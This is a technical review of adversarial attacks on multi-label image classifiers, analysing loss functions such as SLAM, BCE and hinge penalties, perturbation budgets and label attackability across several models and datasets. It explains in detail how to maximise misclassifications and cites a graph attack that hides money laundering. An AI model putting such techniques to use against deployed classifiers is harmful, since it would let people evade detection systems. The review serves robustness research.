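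ML-DeepFool also uses linear approximations of confidences, which suit them poorly. The slope of the sigmoid at confidence $p$ is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099 for "person" at 99%. At that slope, lowering the confidence by 0.49, to 0.5, would take a logit change of about 49.5, although the logit is only 4.6 above its threshold. If the logit responded linearly, the step would carry it to about −45, where the sigmoid's slope is almost zero. The next round would then try to bring the confidence back up to exactly 0.5, which would take an enormous step. *JMA* likewise notes that ML-DeepFool is more prone to vanishing gradients than attacks that use logits.

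The algorithm printed in Song and colleagues' paper may also make perturbations large. In each round it adds the whole accumulated perturbation to the image instead of just the latest step, so the first step is added again every round. This may be a misprint that does not appear in their code.

MLA-LP's linear approximation can instead undershoot. If its loss is BCE, the loss for removing "person" falls almost linearly with the logit at first, then flattens near the threshold. The approximation predicts that a logit change of about 3.95 is enough, but that would leave confidence in the label at 66%. This would help explain why MLA-LP makes small perturbations and flips few labels. However, van Thiel describes the loss as the difference between confidence and target, and a linear approximation of that would overshoot, as ML-DeepFool does.

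### Giving MI-FGSM the same size

Van Thiel ran the three attacks on 100 images against the Query2Label classifier for MS-COCO. He measured the largest change each attack made to a colour value, then used that size as the budget for MI-FGSM, which targeted all 80 labels with the BCE loss.

| Attack | Mean flips | Largest change, 0 to 1 | In grey levels | MI-FGSM flips at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
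| ML-CW | 76.6 | 0.32 | 82 | 73.2 |
| MLA-LP | 12.0 | 0.044 | 11 | 46.5 |
| ML-DeepFool | 8.6 | 0.99 | 252 | 40.8 |

At the same size, MLA-LP and ML-DeepFool flip far fewer labels than MI-FGSM. ML-CW flips 3.4 more than MI-FGSM, a difference of about five standard errors. It also flips more than SLAM, a loss that van Thiel designed for small budgets, which flips 73.0 at this size. ML-CW therefore leaves visible marks largely because the attacker has specified all 80 labels and the attack accepts any increase in size that flips one more, not because it uses a given size less efficiently than MI-FGSM.

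Flipping the last few labels takes a much larger perturbation. MI-FGSM flips 70.7 labels at a budget of 0.121 in van Thiel's main experiments, and raising the size to 0.32 adds only about 2.5. ML-CW flips 76.6 of the 80 labels on average, so on most images it never flipped them all. On those images, the search for $\lambda$ would have kept increasing the weight on the unflipped labels, and the size term would never have become dominant.

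The ML-DeepFool row is harder to interpret because MI-FGSM does much worse at 0.99 than at 0.32. The true maximum cannot fall as the budget grows, so 40.8 is a poor guide to how many labels a change of 0.99 could flip. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, since no colour value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. Van Thiel's MI-FGSM clips colour values only at the end, so at a budget of 0.99 it can spend many of its roughly 2,500 rounds optimising an image very different from the clipped result.

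Perturbations with the same L-infinity norm can also differ in visibility, because the norm measures only the largest change to any colour value. ML-DeepFool may change a few values by 0.99 and most by much less, while MI-FGSM at the same budget can change every value by 0.99. The same caution applies to ML-CW, which minimises the L2 norm in Song and colleagues' version, although van Thiel's formula uses the L-infinity norm. If van Thiel ran the L2 version, ML-CW probably changed the typical colour value less than MI-FGSM did, which would make its 76.6 flips more impressive.

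An attack can leave visible marks even with a fixed budget if the budget lets it concentrate the change. Van Thiel compared two perturbations of one image, one with an L-infinity budget of 0.024 and one with an L2 budget of 9, chosen so that the two sets of permitted images had equal volume. The L2 attack flipped 52 labels and the L-infinity attack 42, but the L2 perturbation was much easier to see. Changing every colour value by 0.024 gives an L2 norm of 18.6, about twice the L2 budget, so the more visible perturbation may have been the smaller one by the L2 measure. This is only one image, but it suggests that ML-DeepFool leaves marks partly because it uses the L2 norm, as well as because its steps are long.

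### How the size grows with the number of labels

In 2018, Song and colleagues had already tried to invert every label on the two VOC datasets, which have 20 labels each. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset that the classifier had labelled perfectly. The classifier was Inception v3 with sigmoids in place of its softmax. They measured perturbation size as the root mean square change over all colour values, given here in grey levels. The flip counts in the table are calculated from the share of labels that each attack missed.

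| Attack | VOC2007: flips of 20 | Size | VOC2012: flips of 20 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-CW | 9.0 | 9.2 | 19.0 | 10.0 |
| ML-DeepFool | 1.7 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 20.5 |
| FGSM (one step) | 1.2 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 9.8 |

ML-DeepFool again makes the largest perturbation and flips very few labels. ML-CW flips nearly all labels on VOC2012 but fewer than half on VOC2007, even though the perturbations are almost the same size and the networks are of the same type. The number of labels an attack can flip evidently depends heavily on the particular trained model.

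The same experiments include an easier task, in which the attack has to remove one label, add another and leave the other 18 unchanged. For this task, ML-CW needs an average change of 2.4 grey levels on either dataset and achieves at least 95% of the targeted flips. On VOC2012, going from 2 flips to 19 makes the perturbation about four times as large. The attack and the network are the same in both tasks, so the additional flips account for the increase.

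The JMA attack, from the paper of the same name, is a later minimum-norm method that avoids two of ML-DeepFool's weaknesses. It works with logits, and it allows each logit to go past its threshold. For any combination of logit changes $d$, the pseudo-inverse gives the cheapest perturbation under the linear approximation. JMA then chooses the cheapest $d$ that puts every label on the required side:

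$$\min_d \ d^T (JJ^T)^{-1} d \qquad \text{subject to} \quad s_j\,(z_j(x) + d_j) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every label } j$$

In the middle row of the two-gradient table, this choice gives changes of +1 and +0.99 and a step of length 1. The problem has one constraint per label, so it grows with the number of labels rather than the number of possible predictions, $2^m$. If the perturbation reaches the target, JMA searches between the new image and the previous one for a smaller change that still succeeds. Otherwise, JMA takes a short step in the same direction, recomputes the gradients and tries again.

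*JMA* tests this on 200 images from VOC2012, with target predictions that differ from the original in a chosen number of labels. An attack succeeds only if all 20 labels match the target. The table shows each attack's highest success rate and the root mean square change in grey levels, averaged over the successes. The conversion to grey levels assumes that the paper's size figures are mean squares. The paper's formula is for a root mean square, but that would make some successful perturbations smaller than a thousandth of a grey level.

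| Labels to flip, of 20 | JMA success | Size | ML-CW success | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2 | 100% | 0.4 | 100% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.4 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 4.2 | 72% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 26% | 8.5 | 0% | – |

The perturbation grows steeply with the number of labels flipped, even for JMA, which is designed to keep it small. Part of this growth comes from JMA's settings. With shorter steps, JMA flips 10 labels with a perturbation of size 1.7, but succeeds on only 56% of images. ML-CW does at least as well at about that size, but takes around 2,200 seconds per image, compared with about 400 for JMA. JMA's main advantage at 10 labels on this network is therefore speed.

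When all 20 labels have to flip, JMA flips 68% of them on average, or 13.6 labels. ML-CW flips fewer than 2, while Song and colleagues reported 19 for it on the same dataset and network type. Different training losses and search settings may explain some of the gap between the two ML-CW results. *JMA* started ML-CW with $\lambda$ at 0.01 or 0.5, while Song and colleagues started it at 100,000, so flipped labels counted for much less in *JMA*'s early runs.

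MLA-LP fails on every image when five or more labels have to flip. *JMA* notes that Zhou and colleagues tested MLA-LP on attacks that change a single label. Its 12 flips in van Thiel's comparison therefore come from a task very different from the one it was built for.

Results on another network, ResNet50, weaken the conclusion that the target alone explains ML-CW's marks. With 10 of 20 labels to flip, raising the starting $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and doubling the gradient steps increased ML-CW's success rate from 37% to 59%. The average change rose from about 6 grey levels to about 85. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.88 to 0.16, so little of the original structure survived. JMA succeeded on 94% of images with an average change of about 1.8 levels and a similarity of 0.98, so ML-CW's search produced far larger changes than the labels required.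 Van Thiel's comparison could not show this because MI-FGSM may also be far from the best perturbation at large sizes.

On MS-COCO, JMA changed 10 of 80 labels in every image. The average perturbation was 0.7 grey levels for a Swin-B transformer and 1.1 for a network built on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. ML-CW never succeeded on Swin-B and succeeded on at most 21% of images for the CLIP network. Its results on Swin-B differed from the target in about 16 to 19 labels, compared with about 10 for an unaltered image, so it made more unwanted label changes than wanted ones. JMA needed only small perturbations here, but these tests changed at most 10 labels, so they do not show how large a perturbation is needed to invert all 80.

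### Are these attacks unconstrained?

Van Thiel writes that in earlier work on multi-label attacks "there has been no notion of a budget". As he ran them, ML-CW, ML-DeepFool and MLA-LP have no upper limit on the size of a perturbation, although ML-CW penalises size and the other two try to minimise it. If the smallest perturbation that an attack can find changes a colour value by 200 grey levels, the attack returns it.

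Song and colleagues write that they controlled an upper bound on the root mean square change in their experiments to compare their methods fairly, and that they stopped ML-DeepFool after twenty rounds to prevent excessive distortion. The formulas of ML-CW and ML-DeepFool do not include this bound.

Other multi-label attacks did include a budget. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022), which appeared at about the same time as van Thiel's study, describes an attack that raises the BCE loss on labels the attacker chooses in advance, while keeping $\|r\|_p$ at or below $\epsilon$. Because the attacker has to choose the labels, the paper does not contradict van Thiel's narrower claim to be the first to study maximum-flip attacks under a budget.

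ML-CW is close to a budgeted attack. Suppose gradient descent finds the exact minimum for some $\lambda$, at a perturbation of size 0.05. No other perturbation of size 0.05 or less can have a lower total hinge penalty, because it would also make the whole sum lower. Each $\lambda$ therefore corresponds to a budget, but the attacker does not know which one until the run ends. To respect a budget, the attacker could lower $\lambda$ when the perturbation is too large, and keep the one with the most flips among those that fit. Because the problem is not convex, some budgets might have no matching $\lambda$, in which case the attacker could use a slightly smaller perturbation.

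A ceiling on the perturbation would remove the largest marks, but it would not make ML-CW a good maximum-flip attack. In the two-pixel example with labels $a$ and $b$ and a budget of 0.6, with the hinge penalty applied to the logits, gradient descent on both penalties again ends at (0.6, 0), where the total penalty is 0.8 and neither label has flipped. The total penalty is the same at (0.6, 0.4), but label $a$ has flipped there.

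## How should the loss divide a small budget among the labels?

Van Thiel attacked an MS-COCO image with a budget of 0.02, using MI-FGSM and the BCE loss to target all 80 labels of the Query2Label classifier. Most confidences rose considerably, but 14 of the 80 labels ended between 0.4 and 0.5 and did not flip. A confidence of 0.4 corresponds to a logit of −0.41, so all 14 were close to the 0.5 threshold. His histograms for the ASL classifier on MS-COCO show a similar pattern, with many absent labels rising from near zero to between 0.3 and 0.5.

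The attack may flip more labels if it leaves some alone and pushes others past the threshold. Van Thiel's CLASS method does this by removing labels from the target set. His SLAM method keeps every label as a target and changes the loss instead.

### The weight of each label

The loss adds up one penalty per label, so its gradient is also a sum. If $\ell_j$ is the penalty for label $j$ and $z_j$ is the label's logit, the chain rule gives

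$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial z_j}\, \nabla_x z_j$$

The gradient $\nabla_x z_j$ describes how each colour value affects label $j$'s logit and does not depend on the loss. The factor in front of it depends on the loss and the label's current confidence. The absolute value of this factor is the label's weight. Van Thiel writes the same sum with confidences in place of logits.

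Let $s$ be the confidence of a label the attack is trying to add. The BCE penalty is $-\ln s$, with slope $-1/s$. The sigmoid's slope is $s(1-s)$, so the label's weight under BCE is $1-s$. Van Thiel's alternative, a linear loss with penalty $1-s$, gives a weight of $s(1-s)$. His printed formula has $s-1$ instead, which must be a misprint, because minimising it would lower the confidence.

| Logit of a label to add | Confidence | Weight under BCE | Weight under the linear loss |
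|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 (already flipped) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.235 |
| 4 (already flipped) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

BCE gives the label at −4 about 1.6 times the weight of the label at −0.5, although the second is much closer to flipping. The linear loss gives the closer label 13 times the weight of the distant one. BCE weights labels nearly equally when they are far below the threshold, but the weight falls to 0.5 at the threshold, so Van Thiel's description of BCE as weighting all labels below the threshold equally is inaccurate for labels close to it.

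The same applies to labels that the attack has to remove, except that the BCE weight is now $s$. In the photograph of the person and the fire hydrant, "person" scores 99% and "car" scores 76%, so BCE gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.76. The linear loss gives them weights of 0.01 and 0.18, so "car" counts about 18 times as much as "person".

Only the ratios between weights matter, because MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its total size and then uses only signs to choose the step. The small numbers in the linear column therefore do not slow the attack. The ratios affect which way a colour value moves when labels need opposite changes. If raising one colour value raises the logit of the label at −0.5 and lowers the logit of the label at −4 by the same amount, BCE lowers the colour value because it gives the distant label more weight, while the linear loss raises it. Either way, the colour value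 moves by a full step, so only one of the two labels benefits.

With 80 labels, the number of distant labels also matters. Suppose 6 absent labels have a logit of −0.5 and 70 have a logit of −4, and all the logits have gradients of similar size. The 6 labels at −0.5 then get 5% of the total weight under BCE and 53% under the linear loss.

The linear loss is less suitable when the budget is large enough to flip nearly every label. Suppose 70 labels have already flipped and reached a logit of 2, while 10 remain at −4. BCE gives those 10 labels 54% of the total weight, but the linear loss gives them only 2% and mostly keeps pushing labels that have already flipped.

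Van Thiel's experiments match both calculations. In his two-pixel simulation, the linear loss crossed two of the five boundaries in both the small and the large box, while BCE crossed none in the small box and all five in the large one. On the ASL classifier for MS-COCO, the linear loss flipped more labels than BCE at small budgets and fewer at large ones. At a budget of 0.004, the linear loss pushed more labels across the threshold than BCE did, and it left more labels below a confidence of 0.1 and fewer between 0.3 and 0.5.

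The linear loss does not help when two competing labels are equally far from their thresholds. Labels $a$ and $b$ in the earlier two-pixel example start at the same confidence, so both losses weight them equally, and the attack flips neither label at a budget of 0.6.

### How SLAM mixes the two losses

SLAM stands for "Smart Loss-function for Attacks on Multi-label models". It is a weighted average of the two losses:

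$$L_{\text{SLAM}} = w\,L_{\text{BCE}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{linear}}, \qquad w = p\,q$$

Here $p$ is the share of labels that the attacker expects to flip within the budget, and $q$ limits how much BCE the mixture can contain. If the attacker expects few flips, $w$ is small and the loss is close to linear. As that number rises, the loss moves toward BCE.

Adding the two weights gives the weight of a label that the attack is trying to add:

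$$w(1-s) + (1-w)\,s(1-s) = (1-s)\big(w + (1-w)s\big)$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $s$ is $1 - 2w - 2(1-w)s$. Setting it to zero gives the confidence at which a label has the most weight:

$$s^* = \frac{1-2w}{2(1-w)}$$

With $w = 0$, a label's weight peaks at the threshold confidence, 0.5. The peak moves to 0.33 at $w = 0.25$, 0.17 at $w = 0.4$, and 0 at $w = 0.5$. Above $w = 0.5$, the weight only falls as the confidence rises, so the most distant labels always have the most weight. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, setting $q = 0.5$ keeps $w$ from exceeding 0.5. Van Thiel reached the same conclusion by plotting the slopes, and he used $q = 0.5$ in his main experiments.

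Even a small amount of BCE changes the weights considerably, because it gives distant labels large weights. If the attacker expects 8 flips out of 80, $p$ is 0.1 and $w$ is 0.05. The label at a logit of −0.5 then has about 4 times the weight of the label at −4, compared with 13 times under the linear loss alone.

Because $q = 0.5$, SLAM never becomes plain BCE. Even when $p$ is 1, it is half BCE and half linear loss. In the example with 70 flipped labels and 10 remaining ones, this mixture gives the remaining labels 39% of the weight, compared with 54% under BCE. SLAM will therefore probably do slightly worse than BCE at the largest budgets.

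### Estimating how many labels will flip

Before the attack starts, SLAM requires a rough estimate of how many labels the budget can flip. Van Thiel estimates this number by profiling the classifier. He runs trial attacks with both losses, counts the flips at regular intervals as the perturbation grows, and takes the higher count at each budget. He stops when the slope of the resulting curve falls below 1% of its initial value, and calls the budget at that point $\epsilon_{\max}$. He then fits a third- or fourth-order polynomial $E(\epsilon)$ to these counts and sets $p = E(\epsilon)/m$, where $m$ is the classifier's number of labels.

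Building a profile takes far more computation than a small attack, but the attacker only has to do it once per classifier. For Query2Label on MS-COCO, $\epsilon_{\max}$ is about 0.12, so a profile takes about 307 steps of 1/2560, while an attack with a budget of 0.006 takes about 15. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the confidences and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Counting the flips every 50 steps adds about 6 forward passes. Van Thiel calculates 337 forward and 302 backward passes, which does not match his formula. The formula covers one trial run, so using both losses would double the computation, and averaging over several images would multiply it again.

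The profile gives the same $w$ for every image, although some images are much easier to attack than others. At a budget of 0.006, BCE flips an average of 41.7 labels for ASL on MS-COCO, with a standard deviation of 18.4. A mixture that suits an image with 20 possible flips is unlikely to be the best one for an image with 60. A short trial attack could set $w$ for each image, though this would add a few steps.

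### What SLAM gains over BCE

Van Thiel compared the losses on five combinations of classifier and dataset, at budgets of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of $\epsilon_{\max}$. He ran each attack on 100 random images from the test or validation set. Both BCE and SLAM targeted all labels. The table gives the mean number of flips and the standard deviation across images at the smallest and largest budgets.

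| Classifier and dataset | Smallest budget | BCE | SLAM | Largest budget | BCE | SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, MS-COCO | 0.001 | 4.3 ± 3.5 | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 0.031 | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 79.7 ± 0.9 |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 0.006 | 9.2 ± 5.0 | 11.2 ± 5.9 | 0.121 | 70.7 ± 6.3 | 69.2 ± 6.2 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 0.007 | 8.5 ± 8.5 | 12.3 ± 10.8 | 0.144 | 65.0 ± 13.8 | 65.7 ± 12.8 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 0.011 | 7.1 ± 2.7 | 11.5 ± 3.6 | 0.234 | 42.9 ± 8.4 | 44.7 ± 8.7 |
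| ASL, VOC2007 | 0.004 | 1.2 ± 1.6 | 1.6 ± 2.0 | 0.082 | 19.8 ± 0.5 | 19.8 ± 0.4 |

The 0.001 budget in the first row was probably closer to 0.0015, since 5% of 0.031 is 0.00155. The attack would then have taken about four steps instead of two or three.

SLAM flips more labels than BCE at the smallest budget on all five models. Its largest relative gain is 62%, on both ASL for MS-COCO and Query2Label for NUS-WIDE (van Thiel reports "up to 61%"). The gains on the other three models are 22%, 44% and 34%. With 100 images, the standard error of each mean is a tenth of the standard deviation. The two 62% gains are about five and ten standard errors of the difference, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on VOC2007 is 0.4 flips, or 1.6 standard errors, and could be due to chance.

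These percentages are large partly because BCE flips so few labels at the smallest budgets. The 62% gain for ASL on MS-COCO is 2.7 extra flips out of 80 labels. In the image at the start of this section, 14 labels stopped just below the threshold. On the same classifier at a similar budget of 0.024, SLAM flips 32.1 labels on average and BCE flips 29.1, a gain much smaller than 14. An attack cannot flip every near miss, because the changes that push one label over the threshold may keep others below it.

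SLAM does best on Query2Label for NUS-WIDE, where it beats BCE at all seven budgets. Its largest absolute gain is at a budget of 0.046, where it flips 27.7 labels and BCE flips 20.9. Van Thiel attributes this to the classifier's robustness, which keeps the attack always short of budget. Even at 0.234, neither loss flips much more than half of the 81 labels. If the profile predicts 45 flips at that budget, $w$ is about 0.28, and labels at a confidence of about 0.31 still have the most weight.

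On ASL for NUS-WIDE, a label's starting confidence is a poor predictor of how easily it flips, yet SLAM still gains 3.8 flips at the smallest budget. SLAM recomputes the label weights in every round, so a label that moves quickly toward its threshold gains weight even if it started far away.

BCE flips more labels in 10 of the 35 comparisons, all at 40% or more of $\epsilon_{\max}$, and by at most 1.6 flips. The clearest case is Query2Label on MS-COCO, where BCE leads by 1.0, 1.6 and 1.5 flips at the three largest budgets. Each difference is less than two standard errors, but all three are in the direction expected from the weights. For ASL on MS-COCO, BCE leads by less than half a flip at each of the four largest budgets, where both losses flip at least 70 labels.

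Van Thiel also repeated the Query2Label experiment on MS-COCO with an L2 budget. This version of the attack does not take the sign of the gradient, so a colour value with a larger gradient moves further. SLAM flipped more labels than BCE at every budget, with 6.7 against 5.3 at the smallest and 56.5 against 55.1 at the largest. SLAM's advantage therefore does not depend on the sign function.

None of these tables includes the linear loss on its own. They show that SLAM beats BCE when the budget is small, but not that mixing the losses is better than using the linear loss for small budgets and BCE for large ones. That simpler rule would need only a rough estimate of where the two curves cross, not a full profile.

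### How much BCE the mixture should contain

To choose $q$, van Thiel ran the same experiment with four values and added up the mean flips over all seven budgets. The table includes the totals for plain BCE.

| Classifier and dataset | BCE | $q$ = 0.25 | $q$ = 0.5 | $q$ = 0.75 | $q$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, MS-COCO | 366.4 | 372.2 | 373.0 | 371.0 | 370.6 |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 301.2 | 302.9 | 306.3 | 305.6 | 305.3 |
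| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 357.8 | 328.8 | 364.8 | 319.8 | 318.3 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 196.6 | 245.2 | 229.7 | 233.3 | 227.3 |

Van Thiel concludes that $q = 0.5$ is the best value overall, but the evidence is weak. On MS-COCO, the totals for different values of $q$ differ by at most 3.4 flips over seven budgets, which could easily be due to chance. On Query2Label for NUS-WIDE, $q = 0.25$ is clearly better than 0.5, by 15.5 flips. This fits his view that the loss should concentrate more on labels near the threshold when the classifier is robust.

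ASL on NUS-WIDE is the only case where $q = 0.5$ does much better than the other values, and those numbers look wrong. Raising $q$ from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 36 flips to the total, and raising it again to 0.75 removes 45. The mixture changes gradually with $q$, so such a sharp peak has no obvious reason. The totals at the other three values are also at least 29 flips below the total for plain BCE. Van Thiel may have run those three attacks under different conditions from the attack with $q = 0.5$.

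The argument from the weights is a better reason to choose 0.5 as an upper limit for $q$. It does not show that 0.5 is the best value for every classifier, and the experiment on Query2Label for NUS-WIDE suggests that an attacker should lower $q$ when few labels can flip.

### Labels that have already flipped

BCE and the linear loss both keep pushing labels that have already flipped. Many attacks make this problem worse with BCE by maximising the loss against the true labels instead of minimising it toward a chosen target. This reverses the order of the BCE weights in the earlier table, so a correct prediction far from its threshold has a weight of about 0.02, while a label already far on the wrong side has about 0.98. The linear loss has the same weights in both directions. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), for example, tests models on MS-COCO with an attack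 that maximises BCE over all target labels at once, at budgets such as 2/255 and 4/255. That attack has a different purpose from counting flips, but its loss would be a poor choice for maximising them.

Researchers have studied this problem more closely in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel and an attack tries to change at least 100,000 predictions. According to *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), pixels that are already misclassified can have the largest gradients under cross-entropy, the multi-class counterpart of BCE. In the worst case, these pixels prevent the attack from changing the remaining ones.

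A hinge penalty avoids this because it is zero for any label that has flipped. But a hinge on the logits gives every unflipped label the same weight, however far it is from the threshold. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) proposed that when many decisions share one budget, the loss should give no weight to decisions that are already wrong and, among the correct ones, more weight to those closer to the boundary. They were attacking classifiers that label every node of a network, such as a citation network, and their budget was the number of links they could add or delete.

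Their proof assumes that each node can be attacked separately and that the budget needed to change a node depends only on its distance from the boundary. Under these assumptions, changing the nodes that need the least budget first produces the most errors, and a loss that meets both conditions makes a greedy attack follow this order. Neither assumption holds for the labels of an image, since flipping one label can let another flip with no extra budget or make it impossible to flip, and labels with the same confidence can need different budgets.

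Cross-entropy violates the first of these conditions and the hinge violates the second. Geisler and colleagues therefore tried a masked cross-entropy, which leaves out every node that is already misclassified. It made a greedy attack more than 200% stronger but hardly improved projected gradient descent. They suggest this is partly because a node loses all its weight as soon as it crosses the boundary, so later steps can push it back, possibly repeatedly.

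Their solution was to keep some weight on nodes that have just crossed, so that they end up safely on the wrong side. They used the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which is the difference between the highest logit of a wrong class and the logit of the correct class. This loss is closely related to van Thiel's linear loss. For a yes-or-no label, the margin is the logit $z$ apart from its sign, and

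$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1 + \tanh(z/2)}{2}$$

The linear loss is a hyperbolic tangent of half the logit, up to constants. Using the full logit instead concentrates the loss much more on labels near the threshold. A label with a logit of −0.5 then has nearly 590 times the weight of one at −4, compared with 13 times under the linear loss. The weight that the linear loss keeps on flipped labels can be useful at small budgets, because later steps might otherwise undo those flips.

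Graph attacks still use this approach. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) use the hyperbolic tangent loss to find changes to a payment network that hide money laundering. In *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting*, Su, Wu and Zhu also argue against treating all the constraints on a multi-label attack alike, especially when no perturbation can satisfy them all.

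### Moving the peak during the attack

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, developed a segmentation attack whose loss has an adjustable peak. If $c$ is the confidence in a pixel's true class, the attack maximises

$$\ell_k(c) = \frac{1 - c^{\,1-k}}{1-k}$$

The paper calls the parameter $q$, but it is written as $k$ here to avoid confusion with the cap in SLAM. The loss is linear at $k = 0$ and approaches cross-entropy as $k$ approaches 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the weight is $c^{\,1-k}(1-c)$, which peaks at $c = (1-k)/(2-k)$. Lowering $k$ moves the peak toward pixels that are further from changing. At $k = -1$, the peak is at 0.67, the same distance from the threshold as SLAM's peak at $w = 0.25$.

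Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values of $k$ on models trained to resist attacks. The table gives the value that produced the strongest attack, meaning the lowest pixel accuracy, on the Pascal VOC and ADE20K datasets.

| Budget | Best $k$ on both datasets | Peak | VOC accuracy: best $k$ / cross-entropy | ADE20K accuracy: best $k$ / cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 88.8% / 89.0% | 55.8% / 57.1% |
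| 8/255 | 0 | 0.50 | 73.1% / 77.4% | 34.5% / 39.9% |
| 12/255 | −1 | 0.67 | 31.5% / 52.4% | 9.8% / 20.3% |

As the budget grows, the best peak moves toward pixels that are harder to change. SLAM relies on the same pattern, so these results support van Thiel's idea on a different task and with newer models. But on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the peak moved slightly in the opposite direction, with the best $k$ going from −2 at the smallest budget to −1 at the two larger ones.

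The poor results for cross-entropy do not carry over directly to van Thiel's BCE attack. Matyasko and colleagues maximise the loss against the true class, which gives the most weight to pixels that are already misclassified, whereas van Thiel minimises the loss toward a target, which gives the most weight to labels that are far from flipping.

SLAM keeps $w$ fixed throughout the attack. TsallisPGD raises $k$ from −2 to 1 over 300 steps, starting with confident pixels and ending with plain cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule on separate validation images and used it unchanged in 21 tests. Its average rank for reducing accuracy was 1.38, the best of six attacks. An attack with masked cross-entropy came second at 2.43, and plain cross-entropy came last at 5.95. Masking worked well here, although it hardly helped projected gradient descent in the graph experiments. All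 six schedules the researchers compared moved from confident pixels toward less confident ones, so the tests do not show whether the opposite order would work better.

In every test, combining the results of several fixed values of $k$ gave a stronger attack than the best single value. On VOC at 12/255, the combination reduced accuracy to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for $k = -1$ alone. A maximum-flip attacker could similarly run BCE and the linear loss on each image and keep whichever result flips more labels. This takes twice as many steps per image as SLAM but needs no profile, and it can use different losses for easy and difficult images at the same budget.

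## Which labels should the attack aim at?

An attacker can leave some labels out and use the whole budget on the rest, instead of reweighting every label as SLAM does. To choose well, the attacker needs to know how far the image is from each label's decision boundary and which boundaries a single small perturbation can cross together.

To leave a label out, the attack gives it a weight of 0 in the BCE loss. The label can still flip by accident. Holding it fixed would leave fewer perturbations to choose from, as *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* points out.

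### How easily a single label flips

Van Thiel attacked each label on its own at a fixed budget and recorded in how many of 100 images the label flipped. He calls this share the label's attackability. He then compared attackability with the classifier's confidence in the label before the attack, and that confidence with how often the label occurs in the training data. The table gives Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 or −1 if two quantities lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. An asterisk marks values that are not statistically significant.

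| Quantities compared | ASL, MS-COCO | Query2Label, MS-COCO | ASL, NUS-WIDE | Query2Label, NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips up: attackability and confidence | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.05* | 0.73 |
| Flips up: training frequency and confidence | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Flips down: attackability and confidence | −0.47 | −0.54 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Flips down: training frequency and confidence | 0.10* | −0.06* | 0.08* | 0.17* |

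On three of the four models, absent labels with higher confidence are clearly easier to add. Confidence accounts for a little over half (the square of the correlation coefficient) of the variation in attackability on these models. The rest must have other causes, such as differences in how strongly the pixels affect each logit.

The second row shows that common labels tend to receive higher confidence even in images that do not contain them. They should therefore be easier to add, although van Thiel did not directly measure how label frequency correlates with attackability. He considers the bias toward common labels undesirable because a classifier should use only the picture. Some of the bias is reasonable, since a common object is more likely than a rare one when the picture is ambiguous.

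For flips down, higher confidence also makes a label harder to remove, but the relation is much weaker than for flips up. The classifiers give nearly all present labels very high confidence, which van Thiel attributes to the asymmetric loss. Confidence is then a poor measure of how far these labels are from flipping, since 99% and 99.9% are almost the same confidence but correspond to logits of 4.6 and 6.9.

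The same problem affects his explanation for ASL on NUS-WIDE. The ASL model gives every absent label a very low confidence, and he argues that the differences are too small to matter. But 0.1% and 1% are as far apart in logits as 99% and 99.9%, so correlating attackability with logits would have been a better test. The training loss may also contribute. ASL applies no penalty to absent labels once their confidence is below 0.05, so training does little to order them. Query2Label's simplified loss has no such cut-off, and its confidences do predict attackability on the same dataset.

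### Labels that move together

To find out which labels are easier to flip together, van Thiel attacked one label at a time and recorded the average change in every label's confidence over 100 images. The changes from one attacked label form one row of a matrix, and he built separate matrices for flips up and flips down. He chose budgets between 0.001 and 0.008 so that the attacked label came close to its target on average. For Query2Label on MS-COCO, with a budget of 0.005, one matrix takes about 13 rounds for each of 80 labels and 100 images, or roughly 102,000 forward and backward passes. The two matrices were approximately negatives of each other, so an attacker can compute one and reverse its signs to approximate the other.

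For this model, the matrix resembles the table of how often labels occur together in the training data. The matrix looked much the same when van Thiel used images from a dataset the model had not been trained on. An attacker can therefore extract these relations from the model without having its training data.

He calls the entries correlations, but they are average changes in confidence. For linear logits, it is easy to see what they measure. An attack on label $i$ with budget $\epsilon$ moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, which changes the logit of label $j$ by

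$$\Delta z_j = \epsilon \; w_j \cdot \text{sign}(w_i)$$

In the earlier two-pixel example, an attack that adds label $a$ raises the logit $2x_1 - 1$ by 1, leaves the logit of label $b$ unchanged and lowers the logit $-x_1 - x_2 - 1$ by 1. These changes match the budget needed to add each of the three labels together with $a$. Adding the first requires no extra budget, adding $b$ requires twice the budget, and no budget is large enough to add the last.

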